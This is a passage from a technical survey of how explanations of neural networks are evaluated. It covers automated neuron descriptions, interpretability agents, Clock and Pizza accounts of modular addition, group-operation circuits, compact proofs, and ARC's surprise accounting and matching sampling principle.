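For example, suppose replacing the neuron with its average changes the output by 0.10, and replacing it with the predictions changes it by 0.04. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.04/0.10 = 0.6. This score takes more computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

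They applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team applied the method to larger models.

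A low score can have causes other than a bad explanation. The simulator may have misread a good one, since even GPT-4 was worse than people at predicting activations from a description. The neuron may also have several unrelated meanings that no short description could cover. Atkinson and Feucht report that when the team searched for directions that were easy to explain, the average score in one layer rose from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for the directions. This supports the idea that neurons are the wrong unit, though a search for high scores will also favour directions that are merely simple.

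An explanation could also score highly because the explainer and simulator both understand it, even if it makes little sense to people. To check for this, Bills and colleagues asked people to compare explanations, and the people preferred those with higher scores.

An accurate description of when a neuron fires may not explain what the neuron is for. OpenAI points out that a neuron that fires on full stops might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help count sentences. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automated explanation to features on a much larger scale. But the experiments on random transformers showed that a feature can score well just by firing on a particular word.

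### What happened under stricter tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) retested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 generated up to 20 words or phrases that fit each description, and the researchers placed them in sentences. They also collected real text that activated the neuron and checked the resulting dataset by hand.

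Two measures summarise the errors:

precision = inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron / all inputs that fit the description

recall = inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron / all inputs that activate the neuron

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50. This means that the neurons failed to activate on about a third of the inputs that matched their descriptions, and that about half of the inputs that activated them didn't match. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 explanations, those that GPT-4 scored higher did not do better on the new test.

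A high score can coexist with so many errors because of the text on which GPT-4 calculates it. Each score used ten passages: five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Suppose an explanation says "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on 2000. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If p is the share of passages that contain it, the probability is

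1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%, so the explanation would almost always get full marks even though half of it is false. Huang and colleagues instead drew examples from the explanation itself, so half of them would mention "2001" and the precision would be 0.50.

They also used interchange interventions, which copy neurons' activations from one input into another, to test whether the neurons affect what the model does. The tasks included converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming capital cities. On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring explanations for the relevant concept had no more effect than randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences had far more effect.

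Someone who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random, whereas a simple measure of activation picked out influential neurons much better. In fairness to the method, a description of what activates a neuron is not a claim that the neuron controls the output, and Huang and colleagues themselves doubt that single neurons are the right unit. But this doesn't explain why the activation measure did so much better than the explanations.

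The explanations are also often vague. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". The explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on pasta or cheese. A vague description is harder to refute, and two judges could give it different scores even if they agree about the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. A program would specify whether pasta counts, but it would lose much of the readability that made prose attractive.

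### Agents that run their own experiments

Some newer systems, called interpretability agents, go beyond describing a fixed set of examples. They are language models that choose experiments, look at the results and revise their hypotheses. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early one, MAIA, which studies image networks by generating and editing pictures. To compare MAIA's explanations with others, its developers had one copy of GPT-4 write prompts for new images based on each explanation. Another copy chose the prompts that should activate the unit most and least according to that explanation, and the developers measured the unit's response to the resulting images. They also built artificial neurons with known meanings. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations of these neurons to those from an older automatic method, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people.

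For real circuits, researchers often check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as published work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested this approach on six circuit analyses, including two of the indirect-object task. They told their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, which parts belonged to each circuit. The agent then used attention patterns, activation patching and a tool that converts intermediate activations into predicted words to work out what each part does. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped parts with similar roles, and GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's explanations to the closest one in the original paper.

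The agent came fairly close to the experts but did not consistently match them. A simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered once, did about as well as the agent. Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent because it tested its ideas on new sentences, but a score based only on the final answer does not measure that testing.

The scoring method is also lenient. The judge has to choose one of the published explanations, so a vague or partly wrong answer can still be the closest match. For one of the six circuits, which has only two groups of parts, a judge choosing at random would be right about half the time.

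Some of the disagreements arose because labels in the published work were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still be reasonable on the original task, but an agent would lose marks for questioning it.

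The more serious problem is memorisation. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific attention heads and their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit, so both the agent and the judge had probably seen the answer during training. This was easy to miss because Claude did not mention recognising the task and mostly used its own terms. On another task, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the paper, but it could guess a similar algorithm from the prompts.

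To see how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Scrambling the results substantially reduced Claude's accuracy once α passed 0.7, so Claude was using the evidence and not only reciting the paper. Below that level, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have recovered the real pattern despite the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

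### Scoring without the experts' answers

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs neither a published answer nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output very little. The team swapped the weights that control where a head attends, and separately the weights that control what it copies, and used the average change in output as the distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The standard measure of how well the head fits is

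fit = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

This score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and negative when a head is closer to another group than to its own. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03 and random groups −0.28. Across five tasks, groups with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts' groups, except on the Pythia-160M version of the indirect-object task, where score and agreement were almost unrelated.

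The calculation uses the groups but not the descriptions. If an agent grouped the heads correctly but labelled the name movers as heads that count commas, the wrong label would not change its score. The swaps are therefore a good check on whether certain heads do the same job, but another test has to establish what that job is.

### Checking the judge

Automating evaluation saves labour, but researchers still need something trustworthy to compare an explanation with. Bills and colleagues score explanations against the network's own activations. The simulator can make mistakes, but researchers can see them, and the method's greatest weakness is the choice of text. In the comparison with published circuits, GPT-5 judges one description against another without examining the network, so its judgement can be no more reliable than its reading of the two descriptions and the original researchers'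 conclusions.

Researchers can test a judge on cases where they know the answer. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method by Singh and colleagues that recovered 88% of the descriptions the team had built into artificial text modules, and about 67% under harder conditions. They warn that the 88% may be inflated, because the method drew its examples from the same dataset as the answers. Planted circuits like those in InterpBench could also help with the problem of memory, since researchers can create new circuits that neither the agent nor the judge has seen.

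A judge that passes such tests may still not measure human understanding. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses language models to test how easily AI agents can interpret models of data, acknowledges that it is unclear how well its tests reflect what people would understand. People may also trust the result too readily. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that the illusion of explanatory depth could grow when people believe that an outside source, such as an AI system, has given them a deep explanation. Researchers could check for both problems by giving people a random sample of the explanations and measuring whether their predictions improve, as Hase and Bansal did. This would take far less work than testing every unit, and it would show whether the automatic scores track what people can predict.

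## Small networks that received several explanations, and proofs as a way to compare them

Exhaustive search can find thousands of explanations that pass the tests for a network of a few neurons, but nobody would have proposed most of them. Researchers have also disagreed about explanations they did propose, after carefully studying networks small enough to examine in full. Two of the disputes concern addition on a clock face and the reordering of a set of objects. These disputes led some researchers to set a stricter standard, under which an explanation must yield a mathematical proof about the network.

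### Addition on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero at some number P, as hours do at 12, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with P = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks first memorised those pairs and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and the team analysed a network to find out what had changed inside it.

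The algorithm they found turns numbers into angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle of one step, 30° on the clock. The right answer, 2, leaves 12 steps, which is a full turn, so it scores 1. The answer 3 scores 0.87, and 8 scores −1. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

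cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

With 113 positions on one circle, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses several circles. The network that the team studied most closely had five, on which adding 1 moves 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions respectively. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer next to it about −2.

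The evidence for this account is strong by the field's standards. A weighted sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing everything the account leaves out improved it, reducing the loss by 70%.

The identity requires multiplying one input by another, which the neurons in an MLP cannot do directly. Yip and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the original account never explained how the neurons produce the required values. They argue that the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one slice of the area under a curve.

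### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and found a different one in very similar networks. They used P = 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to be equal on both numbers. Both networks learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

The network with fixed attention finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. The pair 11 and 3 also adds up to 2, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network then only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which divides the disc into slices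 like a pizza. This takes absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply if it is free to vary.

The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite give a midpoint close to the centre and therefore a weak signal. The scores have an extra factor that expresses this:

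Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor provides a test, because the Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock, should make the right answer's score depend on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues divided the spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. A result near 0 means that the difference between a and b determines the score, as expected under the Pizza. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one. The team also changed each input slightly and compared the effects on the output. These effects should be alike under the Pizza but not under the Clock, and their similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard one.

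When the team restricted the fixed-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. On single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The 75% figure is worrying because a researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have reported that it explained three quarters of the network's behaviour and looked for a small correction, even though the Clock was the wrong mechanism.

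At intermediate attention settings, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, though some may combine the two. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed the team's strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the others for later work.

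Some researchers now doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped all the neurons that contribute to one representation and studied the shape of their activations. Across hundreds of circuits, they found that the shapes were equivalent in networks with fixed and learned attention, and concluded that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues similarly that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders.

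These claims conflict less than they seem to. The failures on opposite pairs were measured, and an equivalence between shapes does not refute them. But there is no agreed standard for how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms. Someone who wants to know which inputs a damaged network will get wrong needs the finer description, though it may not be necessary for comparing networks in general.

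### Two accounts of how networks combine reorderings

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to get another. One element changes nothing when combined with others, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, called S₅, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two reorderings, x and y, and output the combined reordering x⋆y.

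*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that these networks use representations, which assign a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. On this account, the network converts x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with every candidate answer z. The score for z is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for x⋆y⋆z⁻¹, where z⁻¹ undoes z, and it is highest when z is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice the cosine in the Clock algorithm, so the account extends that algorithm to every finite group. As evidence, the paper reports that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of a single irreducible representation, meaning one that cannot be split into smaller ones.

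*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) studied the same task and model but described a mechanism that sounds quite different. In this account, each neuron is associated with a coset, which is a shifted copy of a smaller group. For example, the 24 reorderings that move the second object to fourth place form a coset. The neuron's inputs from x and y cancel out if x⋆y is in its coset. Otherwise the neuron can fire, which raises the scores of the answers outside the coset. Each neuron helps to rule out some answers, and the correct answer ends up with the highest score.

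Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both teams had correctly described single neurons without explaining how the neurons work together. The representation account describes the neurons as multiplying matrices but doesn't explain how they do it, the same gap that Yip and colleagues found in modular addition. The coset account requires a neuron's inputs to cancel for results inside the set, but many choices of weights meet this requirement, including bad ones that make the inputs nearly cancel for many results outside it too. The coset account also leaves out the bias, a constant that the network adds to each score.

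Their own explanation starts from a pattern that both teams had missed, which is that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of points. In the simplest case for S₅, these are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and reordering the five objects moves the points onto one another. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. Summing these neurons' contributions gives a score for z that depends only on x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, which expresses how z differs from the right answer. So if the right answer scores highest for one pair of inputs, it scores highest for every pair.

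This account also explains why the earlier descriptions both seemed right, because a neuron has the new structure exactly when it fits both. S₅ has two representations of this kind with matrices of the same size, and the account explains why networks learn one far more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points and 100 neurons.

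Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account with causal interventions, which did not expose the problem. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, the results still favored it.

Theorists have since approached the subject without analyzing particular networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses harmonic analysis to study whether networks trained on any finite group learn its irreducible representations. Results like this could provide the general laws that circuit research mostly lacks.

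### Turning an explanation into a proof

A person who understands why a network works should be able to guarantee that it works without trying every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure explanations. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

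The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input were 9, 10, 11 and 12, the head would give 12 about 71% of its attention, and the model would output 12.

A proof in this framework consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs, and the proof is tight if the number is close to the true accuracy.

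Two kinds of proof require no understanding of the network. One guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true but useless. The other runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. An explanation is useful if it makes a proof shorter than this exhaustive check without making the guarantee much weaker.

Gross and colleagues first used how the network's parts fit together to show that if such a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix those numbers. This left far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs also relied on the explanation of the attention head. For example, numbers well below the largest receive so little attention that the program can treat them as a group, assuming the most harmful one each time.

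| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Almost none | 0% |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one mathematical refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Replace more of the network with cheap approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

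Proving the 95.3% accuracy guarantee takes about four million times less computation than brute force, so even partial understanding is very useful in this case. Further reductions in computation each lower the guaranteed accuracy by much more.

All these proofs assume that the unexplained parts of the network take whatever values would hurt performance most. A proof therefore can't make an explanation look better than it is through a lucky choice of replacement values, as an ordinary ablation can.

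The refinement that raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% shows how loose such assumptions can be. When two quantities depend on the same number, the program can save time by finding the worst case for each separately. But one worst case might require the number to be 5 and the other 60, and it can't be both. The refinement reduces this error by moving most of the shared variation into one of the two quantities. It doesn't change the network or the basic account of the head, so a low guarantee can result from a loose proof as well as from a poor explanation.

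Among proofs of the same type, more faithful explanations seem to give better guarantees. Some proofs replace the head's table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The closer a network's table was to that pattern, the better its guarantee tended to be. The trend was clear but noisy, and accounted for 41% of the variation between networks in the type of proof where it was clearest.

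Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using compact proofs to measure accuracy and simplicity, two virtues of explanations that are otherwise hard to score together. Jaburi also worked on the group networks, so their recommendation is not independent.

### Comparing the rival accounts

Wu and colleagues used the same standard to compare explanations of the group networks. Their programs work as follows:

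1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads its closest rival in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could shift that lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible shift.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points. If the real network can shift that lead by at most 4 points, the right answer is certain to win. If the shift could be as large as 12, the proof guarantees nothing for that input, even if the real network gets it right.

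They trained 100 networks on S₅ and applied the method to each. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average. The program based on shuffled points took 0.75 seconds, since it needs to check only one input to the idealised network. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but gave no guarantee for roughly half. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any of them.

When the team examined the networks without a good guarantee, they found that many did not have the structure the new account proposed. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. Yet all the networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so a researcher who checked only those properties would have concluded that the new account held for every network.

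The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence. Someone has to translate a prose explanation into a program, and no rule determines how. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic, and that the coset account contains insights the zero does not reflect. For this reason, they regard proofs as a complement to interventions. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one is only weak evidence against it. Interventions are more useful for refuting explanations, because a failed one can rule an explanation out while a successful one barely supports it.

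Their main comparison also does not include a program for the representation account. The objection to that account is that it leaves a step unexplained, and a defender could try to explain it. A tight guarantee does not show that an explanation is the only one, because another explanation could support an equally short and tight proof. The method would then give no reason to prefer either.

### Why guarantees weaken as networks grow

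The main objection to this standard is that a proof has to cover coincidences that never happen. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network. Its table of attention scores is the product of several matrices and is very close to a single pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next one. Simplifying the finished table caused only a small error. When they simplified the matrices separately, each error was again small, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the most harmful way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

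More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit on the error passes from one layer to the next:

limit after this layer = K × limit after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this unless somebody explains why they do.

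The disagreement depends on whether there is usually a short reason, understandable to people, why noise fails to build up across layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there isn't. If they are right, a person could know everything worth knowing about a large network and still be unable to prove much about it, and insisting on proofs would mean rejecting good explanations. The opposing concern is that incomplete accounts of the group networks passed earlier tests because those tests were lenient about unexplained parts. As a compromise, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what the unexplained parts typically do instead of assuming the worst.

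A proof also needs a precise statement of what the network is supposed to do. That statement is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers. Nobody has an equally precise definition of an honest answer or a harmful request, so a compact proof about either would have to start from a definition that people could dispute.

### Extensions since 2025

Until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. For now the method works only in principle, because its bounds for a whole model are vacuous (too loose to guarantee anything), although its bounds for a single MLP layer are not.

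Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the features' combined effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised that share to 60%, and its reconstructions remained almost as accurate. Proofs should be easier when features overlap less, but the improvement has not yet produced a useful guarantee for a full model.

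Other researchers have proved narrower guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find circuits in image models and prove that each circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Each proof covers only that region rather than the whole task, and a person would still have to work out what the parts of the circuit do.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied a similar approach to language models. Researchers often study a replacement model, a more interpretable stand-in for part of a network. Ladner and Althoff asked how much the stand-in could differ from the original on any input close to a given sentence, meaning any input in a region that contains synonyms for each word. A verification program calculated an upper limit on the largest difference, and a search for inputs with large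 differences gave a lower limit.

Having both limits helps with the objection about worst cases, because together they show how much of a poor result is due to pessimism. In GPT-2, the upper limit grew in later layers, but so did the discrepancies that the search found, so the stand-ins were less faithful there. Retraining the sparse autoencoder for one layer with verification in mind reduced its upper limit by about 90%.

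The features were still sensitive to wording. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym kept only eight or nine of the 20 strongest sparse autoencoder features in the top 20 (an overlap of 0.27). Paraphrasing the whole sentence kept about two. Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 under a change of synonyms. The stand-in may not be the only cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-word replacements. Their verification programs can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate region for each layer from sample activations. Their guarantees therefore apply to one layer at a time.

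## Scoring an explanation by surprise and by how well it predicts without sampling

ARC has given up on proofs for large networks because the guarantees from proofs weaken as networks grow. It has also dropped human understanding as the standard. It wants mathematical explanations that a computer can use to predict a network's average behaviour. It judges them by how much they leave to chance, or by how accurate the predictions are for the computation they take.

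### Assuming no structure until someone points it out

ARC calls these heuristic explanations. The initial estimate assumes that the parts of a system are unrelated, and it changes when someone points out a relationship. People reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess for anyone who knows of no pattern.

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives a small example. A circuit outputs TRUE if x₁ and x₂ are both true and x₂ and x₃ are both true. Each input is true half the time, so each pair is true a quarter of the time. Treating the pairs as unrelated gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for how often the circuit outputs TRUE. But x₂ belongs to both pairs, and once someone points this out, the estimate becomes the correct 1/8.

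Undiscovered structure can make a heuristic explanation wrong, which can't happen with a valid proof. But the heuristic estimate is often much closer to the truth than a proof's guarantee. For the network that outputs the largest of several numbers, ARC took the reasoning of one compact proof and replaced its worst-case limits on the errors with estimates. The resulting accuracy estimate was much closer to the network's real accuracy than any of the proofs' guarantees.

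The approach depends on ARC's no-coincidence principle, a conjecture that if a system behaves in a way that the default assumptions make very unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. Under this conjecture, a heuristic argument can still be wrong, but a better one exists when it fails.

### Surprise accounting

To score a heuristic explanation, ARC asks how surprising the behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads ten times in a row is worth 10 bits. The score has two parts:

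total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first part of the score counts how often something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. It penalises long explanations, much as the length of a proof does. The second part penalises explanations under which the behaviour is still unlikely. A lower total is better.

ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit are each a tree of seven AND or OR gates that receives all eight inputs. NOT gates reverse some of the signals, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE on every input tried, even though the arrangement looks random.

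An empty explanation has a surprise of 0. The behaviour then has a surprise of 256 bits, one for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, because each output could have been TRUE or FALSE.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each of the 256 outputs is now only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

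The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two always has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. The signals in the first layer are therefore exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If nobody has noticed a pattern in the AND and OR gates, the correlation should halve at each layer, and it is −0.125 by the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE to

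0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125

The pattern covers 15 pairs and takes 15 bits to describe, in addition to the 1 bit for the final gate. The 256 outputs add 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17. This is hardly any better than before, because the bits used to describe the pattern almost cancel the gain in prediction.

The explanation improves once we notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this makes the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. One of the two is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. Describing the seven pairs of gates adds 7 bits to the explanation and leaves no surprise in the behaviour.

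| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The score also helps decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, adding a negated copy and joining the two with an OR gate, so any further structure would be a coincidence. In general, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation, also in bits, that went into selecting the system. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this a full understanding. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

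### The count depends on what could have happened instead

Surprise is relative to a reference class, meaning the alternatives someone considers possible and how likely each one is. The 256 bits in the example come from treating the output on each input as a separate coin toss. We could instead draw the whole circuit at random, with every gate equally likely to be AND or OR and every possible NOT gate present half the time.

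The full explanation lists 23 conditions. Each holds in half of all such circuits, so one circuit in 2²³ meets all of them, and every circuit that does always outputs TRUE. The behaviour therefore has a probability of at least 1 in 2²³, so its surprise without an explanation is at most 23 bits. By this count, the full explanation is no better than having no explanation.

A defender of the original count could reply that nobody would know this probability without first finding the pattern or checking a vast number of circuits. Separate coin tosses may better describe what someone expects before analysing the circuit. Elsewhere, ARC similarly describes probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. But then the score depends on which gambler we imagine and what they have already worked out.

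Measuring the surprise of the explanation itself involves similar choices. The final gate adds 1 bit if it could only have been AND or OR, and 2 bits if it could have been any of four equally likely kinds. ARC describes this surprise both as the number of times the explanation happened to work out and as its number of free parameters, and these can differ. "The bottom half is the negation of the top" arguably has no free parameters, though 22 separate details had to match for it to be true. ARC's choices in the example are natural, but no rule requires them. Differences of a few bits between explanations of a real network would therefore mean little, but a fall from 107 bits to 23 under a consistent way of counting is informative.

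### The matching sampling principle

ARC now mostly uses a second test that avoids much of this bookkeeping. An explanation passes if it lets a computer estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

Anyone can estimate an average by running the network on N random inputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. If we write ε² for 1/N, sampling takes 1/ε² runs and has a squared error of ε² times the variance. According to the matching sampling principle, which ARC puts forward as a conjecture, every kind of network has an estimator that can do as well. For every network of that kind there is also an explanation, not much longer than the network's list of parameters, such that for any ε:

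- the estimator's runtime is of order 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most ε² × the variance of the output;
- the estimator is mechanistic.

For example, with ε = 0.01 the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most 1/10,000 of the variance.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts about a network have no explanation. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only 10 of its input bits and happens to be TRUE for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations. An explanation can identify the 10 bits, but the 49% is an accident, so the estimator has to check the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it will do at most slightly better than sampling.

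Understanding a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each holds on one input in a million, and someone understands the model well enough to know the conditions are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. ARC calculates that confirming this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. ARC wants an alternative to sampling because of catastrophes this rare.

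### Stopping the explanation from containing the answer

There is an obvious way to cheat. If the estimator only has to produce one number, the explanation can simply include that number.

ARC prevents this by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation has to be the same for every context. The estimator then receives a random context and has to estimate the average output over x for that context. Its error also has to be small on average over contexts:

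average over c of [(estimate for c − true average for c)²] ≤ ε² × average over c of [variance for c]

If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, each with its own average. An explanation about as long as the network can't list all the averages, so it has to contain something more general about how the network works. ARC requires good performance only on average, because a worst-case context could encode a complicated program that the explanation doesn't cover.

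An explanation is not much help if nobody can find it, so ARC has another version of the principle. In this version, a second algorithm tracks training and gradually builds the explanation, in roughly the time it takes to train the network.

### No definition of "mechanistic"

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". This matters a great deal because random sampling already meets the first two conditions, so the conjecture adds only the third.

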